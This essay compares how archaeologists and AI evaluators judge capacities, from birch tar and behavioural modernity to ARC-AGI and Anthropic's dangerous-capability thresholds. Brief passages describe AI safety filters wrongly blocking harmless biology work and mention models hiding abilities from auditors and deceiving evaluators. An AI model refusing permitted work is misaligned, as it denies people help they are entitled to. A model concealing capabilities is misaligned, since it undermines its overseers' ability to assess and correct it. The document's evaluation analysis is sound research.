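When a model does well on some tasks and badly on similar ones, critics often conclude that it never had the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine this argument as part of a debate about whether language models have minds. They call it the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. A model that has a capacity should succeed reliably on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
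2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or had memorised questions that the tutor reused.

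Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be informative, but reply that the argument fails if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, in which case the failure is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

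People can make predictable mistakes on a task even when they have the ability it tests. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. We don't conclude from people's answers that they can't check a question against what they know. In another experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list.

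This reply is a persuasive argument against treating a single failure as decisive, but it doesn't establish that the capacity is present. The pattern of failures can help decide between the explanations. If a model miscounts letters in ordinary words but counts correctly when spaces separate the letters, tokens were probably the obstacle. If it fails mainly on questions written after its training ended, it probably memorised the earlier ones, as the student did.

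### How independent evidence exposes a false sign

A process that imitates one sign of an ability will rarely imitate a completely different one. For birch tar, the second sign could be the place where people made it. Kozowyk and colleagues suggest looking for stones with tar on them, or small pits of baked earth with traces of tar. They expect such finds to be rare, partly because people may have made tar away from their camps.

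Investigators can combine several signs by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose an archaeologist thinks a lump of tar is equally likely to come from an underground method or an open fire, so the odds are 1 to 1. Three chemical signs always appear in underground tar, and each appears in 20% of tar from open fires. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5, in favour of the underground method. If the lump has all three signs and they are independent, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The odds become 125 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99.

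Now suppose the signs share a source of error. In 10% of tar from open fires, contact with peat produces all three signs. In the other 90%, each sign appears independently with probability 1/9, so each still appears in 20% of all tar from open fires (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance that tar from an open fire has all three signs is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101. The combined likelihood ratio is only 1/0.101, or about 9.9.

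| Signs found | Ratio if independent | Probability of underground method | Ratio with the shared error | Probability of underground method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.96 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3,125 | above 0.999 | just under 10 | 0.91 |

With the shared error, the ratio can never reach 10, however many chemical signs the archaeologist adds. An archaeologist who overlooked the peat would think there was less than a 1% chance of being wrong after three signs, when the real chance was about 9%. Measuring each sign separately would not reveal the mistake, because each would appear in 20% of tar from open fires whether or not the signs shared an error. Kozowyk and colleagues suggest burying modern tar in different soils to learn which signs the ground affects. That would do more to settle the question than adding another chemical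 sign with the same weakness.

Evaluators make the same mistake if they count three benchmarks as independent evidence when all their questions circulated on the same websites. A second benchmark would add little if the model had memorised both. New, unpublished tasks would add more, as would experts' judgement of the model's work on a real project. These can also mislead, for example if an expert is too easily impressed by fluent writing, but leaked benchmark answers would not affect them.

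### Evidence from inside the model

Evaluators can also examine the activity inside a model while it answers a question. Suppose a model correctly names the currency used in the city where a composer was born. It may have worked out the country and then recalled its currency, or it may have memorised the answer to that exact question. Researchers can look for a representation of the country by training a probe, a small program that learns to detect one kind of information in the model's internal activity.

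A network can hold information it doesn't use, so finding the country in its activity doesn't show that the model used it to answer. A powerful probe may even be working out the country on its own from other clues. Researchers can test whether the model uses the country by altering the activity to represent a different one. If the model then names the new country's currency, it was probably using the country to reach its answer. A memorised answer would be more likely to stay the same.

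This kind of evidence can distinguish between processes that give the same output. So far it works best for small networks, like the one that learned a form of addition, and for short, well-defined questions. Nobody can yet trace every step by which a leading model completes a long research or programming task. Researchers also have to guess which intermediate steps to look for, so if they don't find the country, the model may have reached the answer in another way. Altering the activity can disturb unrelated processes, which makes a wrong answer afterwards hard to interpret.

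A result for one question may not apply to the next, since the same network can have a memorised answer to one and a general method for the other. Outside evaluators usually can't run these tests on closed models. Evaluators who do have access also need fresh questions, because if they study the model only on leaked ones, they may learn how it recalls answers but very little about how it solves new problems.

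## Criteria that change after the evidence arrives

After Schmidt's team made birch tar beside an open fire, archaeologists had good reason to stop treating a lump of tar as proof of planning. They changed the criterion in response to new evidence, and improved it. But researchers can also raise a criterion because a species or machine they expected to fail has just met it. Archaeologists have argued for decades about which of these reasons explains the changes to the criteria for behavioural modernity, the supposed signs of a fully modern mind.

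### The list and the revolution

Meneganzin and Currie (2022), in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*, explain that art, ornaments and other signs of complex culture seemed to become established only after about 100,000–50,000 years ago, long after the first *Homo sapiens* skeletons. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this delay the "sapient paradox".

Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, listed ten signs of modern behaviour that appear in the record starting 50,000–40,000 years ago. They include undisputed art, elaborate graves, shaped tools of bone and ivory, fishing, and good stone carried over scores or hundreds of kilometres. Klein attributed these signs to a change in the brain's internal organisation, reasoning that brains had already reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago. Klein admitted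 that fossil skulls preserve very little evidence of that organisation.

Archaeologists had drawn up the early lists from European sites. One of Klein's ten signs was the ability to live in the coldest parts of Eurasia, which nobody who stayed in Africa could have shown.

In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) found evidence in the African record of blades, bone tools, long-distance trade, pigment processing and art tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution, at sites far apart in space and time. They concluded that people in Africa had assembled these behaviours gradually, beginning 250,000–300,000 years ago. Their argument was hard to dismiss because they largely kept their opponents' criteria and disputed the dates.

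Researchers soon criticized the criteria themselves. As Meneganzin and Currie recount, d'Errico objected that McBrearty and Brooks had still based their list on finds in particular regions rather than on a comparison of societies around the world. Henshilwood and Marean argued in 2003 that such lists lacked a theory, and that some items might reflect pressure on food supplies rather than a new ability. Seasonal movement between camps was a particularly poor sign, because some other animals also move with the seasons.

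Henshilwood and Marean preferred to look for symbolic objects. Meneganzin and Currie call such a single decisive marker a "golden spike" and think it repeats the old mistake. If researchers define modern behaviour as the symbolic behaviour of *Homo sapiens*, they know in advance which species will meet the definition.

### How much evidence an early find needs

Klein responded to early African art by asking for more evidence. In 1995 he accepted claims of art older than 50,000 years only if they involved "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented contexts". The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) quotes his 2000 version of this standard, which requires "deeply stratified, sealed contexts". It also lists the lack of "unequivocal art or ornaments" among the reasons for calling earlier people nonmodern.

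A stricter standard for older finds can be reasonable. Suppose excavators wrongly report an ornament at 2 of every 100 sites of any age, because of a stray younger bead or a natural mark. If they find real ornaments at another 40 of every 100 younger sites, about 95% of the apparent ornaments there are real. If they find real ones at only another 2 of every 100 older sites, half of the apparent ornaments there are mistakes. But this reasoning is circular if archaeologists think early ornaments were rare mainly because they have rejected most early claims.

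Requiring a large number of finds also helps guard against excavation errors, but it doesn't address every excuse for ignoring a find. Scientific American's *The Morning of the Modern Mind* reports that some researchers dismissed early signs of advanced thinking as the work of a lone genius. Even if a lone genius was responsible, that person belonged to the population whose capacity was in question.

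Klein did name a find that would count against his view. At Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, archaeologists had reported carefully shaped barbed points and signs of fishing, apparently 155,000–90,000 years old. If the date was correct, he wrote, modern behaviour and modern anatomy might have appeared together at least 100,000 years ago. He reasonably doubted the date, because larger collections from African sites of apparently similar age contained no shaped bone tools or evidence of fishing.

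Klein's treatment of ochre is harder to judge. At one Australian site, excavators thought that people had used pieces of hematite, a red iron ore, as paint about 53,000 years ago. Klein replied that people might have used them to process hides. He added that worked hematite is more common at southern African sites older than 50,000 years than at much younger ones, including some whose occupants surely painted on nearby rocks. This useful comparison with known painters shows that the amount of hematite is a poor measure of how much people painted, but it doesn't show that the earlier pieces had no symbolic use. Hovers, Ilani and colleagues (2003), in *An Early Case of Color Symbolism*, argued for such a use of 92,000-year-old ochre at Qafzeh Cave in Israel, drawing on meanings of colour that living societies share.

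Hide-working is a poor explanation for engraved designs. Scientific American's *Ancient Engravings Push Back Origin of Abstract Thought* reported two engraved pieces of ochre, about 77,000 years old, from a South African cave. Klein could still set them aside under his published standard because two is not a large number.

The Blombos shell beads are a better test of that standard, because Klein had stated it before archaeologists reported them in 2004. The count has grown from 41 to more than 65, according to The Conversation's *What excavated beads tell us about the when and where*. The beads all come from one species of snail and from layers about 75,000 years old, which comes close to what Klein had asked for. Yet Meneganzin and Currie cite work of his from 2019 that still puts the change at about 50,000–45,000 years ago, and they read him as dating it to when symbolic objects had become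 an established part of the record. That may be a sensible way to date a widespread custom, but it doesn't settle whether earlier people had the capacity.

### Ornaments in Kenya and in France

Klein's 1995 article also shows how one kind of find can lead to different conclusions about different species. Klein attributed the ostrich-eggshell beads from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya, which are about 46,000 years old, to *Homo sapiens* and counted them among the oldest secure signs of a fully modern mind.

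At the Grotte du Renne in France, archaeologists found bone beads or pendants, shaped bone tools and the apparent remains of huts. Three human teeth from the same deposits have features that specialists usually consider Neanderthal. The stone tools belong to the Châtelperronian industry, which dates to about 42,000–36,000 years ago. Similar tools lay with part of a Neanderthal skeleton at another French site. Klein found it "tempting to conclude" that these Neanderthals had adopted the new habits from *Homo sapiens* arriving in Europe.

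Neanderthals may have copied the newcomers. At three sites, Châtelperronian layers seemed to alternate with those of the Aurignacian, which Klein linked to the newcomers, so the two groups may have met. But he saw that copying did not solve his problem, because if Neanderthals could imitate the new way of life, their biology did not prevent it. He had no good explanation for why they hadn't adopted it more widely, and he called the Châtelperronian "a major puzzle". Besides, bead-makers in Kenya presumably learned from one another, and nobody treats that as a sign that they lacked the capacity.

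An archaeologist can draw different conclusions from similar finds without using a double standard. Suppose an ornament is ten times as likely to turn up if its makers had a capacity for symbols. An archaeologist who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the people in Kenya had this capacity will end at 0.91 after finding one. If the same archaeologist starts at 0.1 for Neanderthals, a similar find raises the probability to only 0.53. The archaeologist then has to defend the two starting points. Giving the Neanderthal find less weight as well would require a specific reason, such as evidence that these Neanderthals had traded for finished ornaments.

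By the same rule, if simple association is enough to explain the Blombos beads, as Coolidge and Wynn thought, then Neanderthal pendants from France don't show a sophisticated mind either. Blessing (2025), in *Behavioural modernity is dead*, uses evidence of Neanderthal symbolism to argue that researchers should separate biological from behavioural modernity. This would at least stop them from interpreting an object according to its maker's species.

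### Should archaeologists keep the concept?

*Homo sapiens is as Homo sapiens was* (Shea, 2011) proposed abandoning the concept of behavioural modernity. The concept implies that the earliest *Homo sapiens* varied their behaviour much less than people did after 50,000 years ago. Shea tested this on East African sites and concluded that it was false. According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2011) summary, stone tools from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago show no steady accumulation of techniques but vary widely throughout, which Shea attributes to changing needs and conditions. He wants archaeologists to study that variation and its causes.

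Shea's test is strong evidence against a sudden change in toolmaking, but stone tools can't show whether people began to use symbols more often. In *Behavioral Modernity vs. Complexity*, Shea (2018) complains that archaeologists linked projectile weapons to modern minds only after finding early weapons. His proposed replacement is that increasingly complex variation in stone tools after 300,000–200,000 years ago most likely reflects a developing relationship between technology and spoken language. That link needs a theory and independent support as much as the one he rejects.

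Meneganzin and Currie object to the search for a single boundary that a population has either crossed or not, a habit they call "Rubicon expectation". In their view, traits appeared, disappeared and returned in several places and probably in several species, so archaeologists should ask what allowed them to last. They prefer explanations based on population and learning, partly because the evidence for them is better. Africa's population grew substantially before people spread into Eurasia, while geneticists had found no genetic change that swept through the whole species just before 50,000 years ago.

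The view that traits come and go in any population is hard to test, because very few finds could contradict it. It would be easier to test if it also predicted where traits should last, for instance in large, well-connected populations more than in small, isolated ones.

In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) agree that no cognitive threshold separates species that can build on earlier generations' knowledge from those that cannot. Some researchers think this ability depends on a special talent for imitation. Sterelny and Hiscock reply that many difficult forager skills, such as tracking, don't consist of movements a learner could copy. Even a handaxe maker can't repeat a fixed sequence, because every stone differs in shape and in how it breaks.

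Sterelny and Hiscock also offer an explanation for why some techniques appear early but remain rare. Tools with handles, for example, are known from before the African Middle Stone Age, which began about 300,000 years ago. They may have been almost too difficult for earlier minds. But new techniques also take time and effort to establish. While only a few people make a tool, children have little chance to play with it or watch others make it, and a few deaths can wipe out the skill. Sterelny and Hiscock say that such social and economic causes are enough to explain the record, though they accept that changes in the brain may have contributed. The evidence is too thin to reject their explanation, and it may also be too thin to reject the explanation that earlier minds were more limited.

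One proposal would define behavioural modernity as entering the range of ways of life that ethnographers have recorded among mobile foragers. This is fair to living people, who all qualify, but it is hard to apply to ancient people. Stibbard-Hawkes showed that peoples within that range can leave almost no durable symbols, so a nearly empty site could have been left by people inside the range or outside it.

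Meneganzin (2025), in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, answers those who want to abolish the concept. She thinks "housekeeping", and possibly a new name, would deal with their main objections, and that a real transition remains to be explained. Killin (2026) argues for retiring the concept. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because whatever term they use, archaeologists can study how complex cultures became established. The old label does most harm when researchers use it to sort populations into modern and nonmodern, and a new label used that way would do the same harm.

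### Three checks on a revised criterion

Three questions help to separate a justified revision from moving the goalposts:

- Did researchers state the criterion before they saw the find it is judging?
- Does it follow from a theory of the capacity?
- Do people or systems known to have the capacity pass it?

The next table applies them to four of the criteria above.

| Criterion | Stated first? | Follows from a theory? | Known possessors pass? |
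|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of traits from Europe | Yes, for later African finds | Only in part | Many would fail |
| Many patterned objects in sealed layers | Yes, for the Blombos beads | Only from a theory of excavation errors | The Mbuti would probably fail |
| Symbolic objects | Yes for the beads, no for the engraved ochre | Disputed | The Mbuti would probably fail |
| Range of known mobile foragers | No | No, it makes no claim about minds | Yes, by definition |

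None of the four passes all three checks. The answers in the third column matter most for claims of incapacity, as the comparison with the Mbuti showed.

These checks have weaknesses. The birch tar case fails the first one, because archaeologists lowered their estimate of what tar shows only after the open-fire experiment. They were still right to lower it, because the experiment revealed an easier process that had always been possible. A late revision is therefore a reason for suspicion but not for automatic rejection. Researchers can reduce the suspicion by applying the new criterion both to finds that played no part in the revision and to finds they accepted under the old one. For example, if a stricter rule for ornaments would also disqualify the beads from Kenya, its supporters have to reject those too.

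A theory offers less protection than it seems to, because researchers can invent one to fit a criterion they already like. A theory is more convincing if it also predicts something else. For instance, a theory that links beads to a larger working memory should predict which other objects from the same period also required one.

Testing a criterion on subjects known to have the capacity can show that it is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. If the criterion is seasonal movement, human foragers who move with the seasons would pass, but so would a migrating herd. Researchers therefore also need to check that subjects without the capacity fail. The same applies when an AI developer rewrites a safety threshold that a model has just reached.

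### How ARC-AGI changed

Evaluators of AI have changed their criteria much faster. ARC-AGI, a series of tests of learning and reasoning, is a useful case because its designers gave reasons for each revision. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the original in 2019. ConceptARC later adopted its format of coloured-grid puzzles. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what a system already knows and how much it has practised. A test of intelligence therefore needs tasks that the system has not practised.

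| Version | Task | Main reason for the change | Scores at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | – | About 20% for the best program in 2020; 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Brute-force search could solve many of the old puzzles | Low single digits for leading models at release; 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
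| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Small games without instructions | Fixed puzzles do not test exploring or finding out what the goal is | Below 1% for leading models at release |

Chollet accepted the o3 result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks but denied that it amounted to general intelligence. Someone who had treated the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark as the final test of intelligence could fairly accuse him of changing the criterion after seeing the result.

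The timing mostly supports the designers. They had started work on the second version well before o3's result, and they previewed the third in July 2025, when leading models were still doing badly on the second. The changes also fit Chollet's definition. Brute-force search, which tries huge numbers of possible rules until one fits, involves very little learning. A model's score on the third version depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people, so the test measures efficiency more directly.

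The second version includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, but the average participant solved just 60% or so of the puzzles they tried. A critic who required a machine to score 85% before accepting that it could reason would have to conclude that many of those people could not reason either.

The designers also look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, so a low score at release partly reflects that choice. It shows that a gap remains, but not that success on the previous version was an illusion.

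### Holding machines to an idealised human standard

The critic who demands 85% makes a mistake that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people perform. Buckner introduced the term to discuss comparisons between species, and Millière and Rathkopf apply it to language models. For example, a critic might claim that a real reasoner would never let an irrelevant detail affect its answer to an arithmetic problem. If the critic tests only models, they may not notice that people fail in the same way.

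Evaluators can avoid this by giving people the same test under the same conditions. They may still want a machine to do better than people in some jobs, such as calculating medicine doses. That is a standard for deciding whether to use the machine, and a machine can have the ability without meeting it.

Millière and Rathkopf add a related bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the tendency to conclude that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from the human one, even when it matches or exceeds human performance. They give the example of a model that adds numbers by a general method that people don't use. They argue that this model can add, whereas a model with an enormous table of memorised sums cannot, because the table is no help with a sum that isn't in it.

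Millière and Rathkopf would treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. One could object that human thinking is the proper standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. But if the definition of an ability includes how human brains physically carry it out, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant.

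Meneganzin and Currie suspect a similar bias in archaeology. They suggest that researchers have sometimes dismissed possible Neanderthal symbols because they assumed the *Homo sapiens* way of using symbols was the only one.

A different method can still be a good reason for doubt if it works only on familiar problems. This is the best argument for harder tests. Evaluators who have found a shortcut, such as some models' reliance on unintended features in ConceptARC, should write tasks that the shortcut cannot solve.

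When critics find that a shortcut can solve part of a test, they should not throw out the earlier successes that the shortcut can't explain. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and brute-force search can solve 50 of the 100. If 45 of the model's successes are among those 50, those 45 are weak evidence that it can learn new rules. Search could not solve the other 35, so a critic who dismisses the whole score still has to explain how the model solved them.

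## How strong the evidence for a dangerous capability must be

If archaeologists wrongly conclude that Neanderthals could not plan ahead, museums display some misleading labels until a better study appears. An error about an AI model can do far more harm. If evaluators overlook a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, people may die before anyone discovers the mistake. False alarms are harmful too, because safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist can hinder vaccine research. Evaluators therefore have to decide how sure they must be before they call a model safe, and how much protection to apply while they are unsure.

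### When protection is worth its cost

Let P be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Let L be the loss to expect if it does and the developer releases it without extra protection, and C the cost of that protection, including the useful work it prevents. Without protection, the expected loss is P × L. With protection that works perfectly, the developer pays only C. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

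P × L > C

or, equivalently, when P is greater than C/L. If the loss would be 50 times the cost of protection, the developer should protect the model whenever P is above 0.02. If the protection would prevent only half of the loss, P would have to exceed 0.04.

The rule shows that no single standard of proof suits every safeguard. If P is 0.1, a filter that costs a fiftieth of the possible loss is worthwhile, but withholding the model from everyone at a cost of a quarter of that loss is not. The rule doesn't give exact answers, because nobody can measure the loss from a catastrophe that has never happened.

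The rule also sets a target for tests. Suppose evaluators start with a prior probability p, find no sign of the capability, and want the remaining probability to be no higher than t. Rearranging the earlier formula for an empty search gives the detection probability they need:

d ≥ 1 − t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)]

With a prior of 0.3 and an acceptable probability of 0.02, d must be at least 0.952. The table gives the required d for other values.

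| Prior, p | t = 0.1 | t = 0.02 | t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.991 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9996 |

In the top left cell, evaluators need no test at all, because they already accept a probability of 0.1.

Reaching a d of 0.95 requires both enough attempts and a reliable test setup. If a capable model would succeed on 1% of attempts, about 300 independent attempts are enough when the setup works. But a single fault in the setup can spoil every attempt, so evaluators also have to be at least 95% sure that there is no such fault. With the 30% chance of a shared fault used earlier, the probability that the model has the capability would stay above 0.11 however many attempts failed.

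Evaluators who check d on models known to have the ability need about 60 detections without a miss, by the rule of three, to be confident that the test misses fewer than 5% of such models. Even if all ten models in the earlier auditing experiment had been hiding an ability and the method had exposed every one, a miss rate of up to 26% would have been plausible.

### Ruling a capability in or out

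Evaluators rule a capability in by showing that a model has it, and in practice they rule it out by showing that the probability of the model having it is below a threshold, t. For many models, the evidence is not strong enough for either conclusion.

Ruling out a capability takes a different test from ruling it in. A model that can't explain how to keep cells alive in a dish is very unlikely to guide a novice through a much harder experiment, so failing the easy task helps rule out the harder one. But a model that passes the easy task may still fail the harder one. As models improve and start passing the easy tests, evaluators may therefore no longer be able to rule out a capability, well before they have enough evidence to rule it in.

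A dangerous capability is easiest to demonstrate where evaluators can safely run the real task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them. An external tester gave it a simulated company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours to break into, and it was the first model to succeed. A few such successes are enough to show that a model can attack a weakly defended network. The same model failed on a simulated industrial control system, but its results were still improving at the token limit, so the failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

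Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so evaluators use written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory problems. Interpreting the results takes much more judgement.

### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In 2025, one threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a May 2025 announcement, Anthropic explained that the policy also required the stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. The company therefore had to rule the capability out before it could use weaker safeguards.

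Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the level of capability that would require stronger safeguards. With its next model, Claude Opus 4, the company "could not rule out the need" for them and applied them as a precaution, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

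The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and blocked a narrow class of harmful content. The classifiers targeted help with long, difficult processes rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model's parameters.

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 partly because it wanted them ready before a model definitely needed them and expected to improve them through use. These reasons had little to do with how dangerous Opus 4 was, so the decision is only weak evidence that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

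Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now puts less weight on classifying tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out" and more on regular reports about the overall risk from its models. This suits the decision rule in that a developer needs to consider probability, loss and safeguards together. However, outsiders will find decisions harder to predict, because a report on overall risk has no single pass mark.

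The card for Mythos Preview, published that April, was the first under the new policy. It distinguishes two risks. The first is that the model gives people with basic training help with known chemical and biological weapons. The second is that it gives groups such as expert-backed teams help with new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. The next table lists four of the tests, with the results that Anthropic had decided to treat as notable.

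| Test | Notable result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4 | A median of 2 for known weapons; at least a third of experts giving a 4 for new ones | Median of 2; no expert gave a 4 |
| PhD biologists used the model to write a procedure for recovering a known virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Ten PhD biologists used it to plan a catastrophic scenario | One plan that was credible and owed a lot to the model | None |
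| The model designed RNA sequences | An average above 75% of human participants, then above the best | Above 75%, below the best |

For known weapons, the evidence was mixed. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way and applied strong safeguards, which made the exact answer less important. For new weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, mainly because it was poor at judging which ideas would work.

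More than a dozen experts took part in the rating, and none gave a 4. Even with only twelve experts, that result would suggest that no more than about 22% of similar experts would give a 4, which is below the required third. But this assumes that the experts were a fair sample and that any expert helped by the model would have noticed. The RNA result is weaker evidence of a limit, because the model could use only one million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that much larger budgets can raise scores on difficult tasks.

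Anthropic also admitted that, read literally, its threshold for new weapons already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since almost any useful assistant gives an expert team "significant help". It used a narrower reading, in which the model would have to provide something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the policy changes. A developer invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold its models have arguably met, but Anthropic has some defence because the narrower reading resembles language from an earlier version of the policy, so it was not invented to excuse Mythos Preview.

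### When staff experience replaces a test

The same card shows more clearly what happens when a model passes tests that evaluators had used to rule out a capability. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one. Earlier models had failed a set of automated research tasks, which was evidence that they lacked abilities they would probably need. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the tasks, which removed the main evidence against the capability. Passing them didn't show that the model had the capability, though, because they were much easier than running a research programme.

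Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on scaffolds. In another survey, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also depends on computing power.

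Anthropic's models had also been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company drew the line between the earlier and recent periods. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that human discoveries explained the increase. The officer responsible for the policy judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

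Staff experience is useful evidence because people at work give a model long, vague tasks that few tests include. The card describes a session in which a user asked the model to check a tutorial repeatedly and still found errors. An automatic score for a short task would have missed that weakness.

Anthropic seems to have examined the evidence for a dangerous capability more closely than the evidence against it. It followed up reports that the model had made major research contributions and found that the contributions were smaller than people first thought, or different. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims could bias the result. It also expected the survey figures to fall if it questioned the respondents further, as had happened with the previous model. If an excavation team re-examined every apparent ornament but none of the objects it had discarded as plain stones, its count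 of ornaments could fall but not rise. To test the conclusion fairly, Anthropic would also need to question staff who saw no great benefit, in case they had used the model badly.

### The verdicts later in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the threshold for new ones.

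The company released Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model had not crossed that threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, quotes some of its biology results. In one exercise, teams worked on scientific problems for 16 hours, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new or important.

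The model saved much more time than before, but its plans still scored low on feasibility. An expert team might supply the missing judgement and use the model only for speed, so these scores are less reassuring about experts than about novices.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on new weapons but complains that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", because nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the outcome. The April card partly addresses this complaint. It specified what result would count as notable on each test, but not how many notable results, or which ones, would mean the threshold had been crossed.

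Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision on AI research. A few days earlier METR, a research group that tests advanced models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The April policy set the threshold at a factor of about 2. Anthropic also updated this threshold in August, so the estimate doesn't prove that the model crossed the current one. But the estimate's range includes the original threshold, which makes it hard to maintain that the capability, as the April policy defined it, has been ruled out.

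### What false alarms cost

Safeguards can block a measurable amount of harmless work. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the general public in June 2026 as Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately set the safeguards to catch too much, and that they affected under 5% of sessions on average. That average can hide a much larger effect on a small group, and biologists seem to have faced much of the disruption. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

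Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August. The safeguards continued to block work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology.

By the decision rule, a safeguard with smaller drawbacks is justified at a lower probability of danger. Suppose the only drawback is blocked work, and a developer would protect the model at any probability above 0.02. If an 85% cut in blocked work left the safeguard just as effective, the threshold would fall to 0.003. Better filters can therefore partly substitute for better tests, because a developer whose safeguard has small drawbacks doesn't need to know exactly how dangerous the model is.

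Exemptions for trusted users further reduce the burden of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with strong biology and security safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

### Other developers and the European code

In 2025, OpenAI reasoned much as Anthropic had for Opus 4. Its Preparedness Framework of that April rated a model's capability High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer, even though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

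Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds caution into the tests instead. It sets thresholds called critical capability levels, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Lowering the score that triggers an alert raises d, because a dangerous model would have to score lower to go undetected. It also produces more false alarms, as a looser definition of an ornament would in archaeology.

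The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers that sign its safety chapter to using elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it during tests. They must at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could do, and give the model the kinds of tools and scaffolds they expect users to have.

These duties give a practical meaning to the "suitable conditions" in the definition of capacity. An evaluator has to consider only the prompts and amount of training that somebody who wanted to misuse the model could plausibly manage. But attackers may have years to work on a model that evaluators had only weeks to test, so a test that matches what attackers can do today can become too weak after the model's release.

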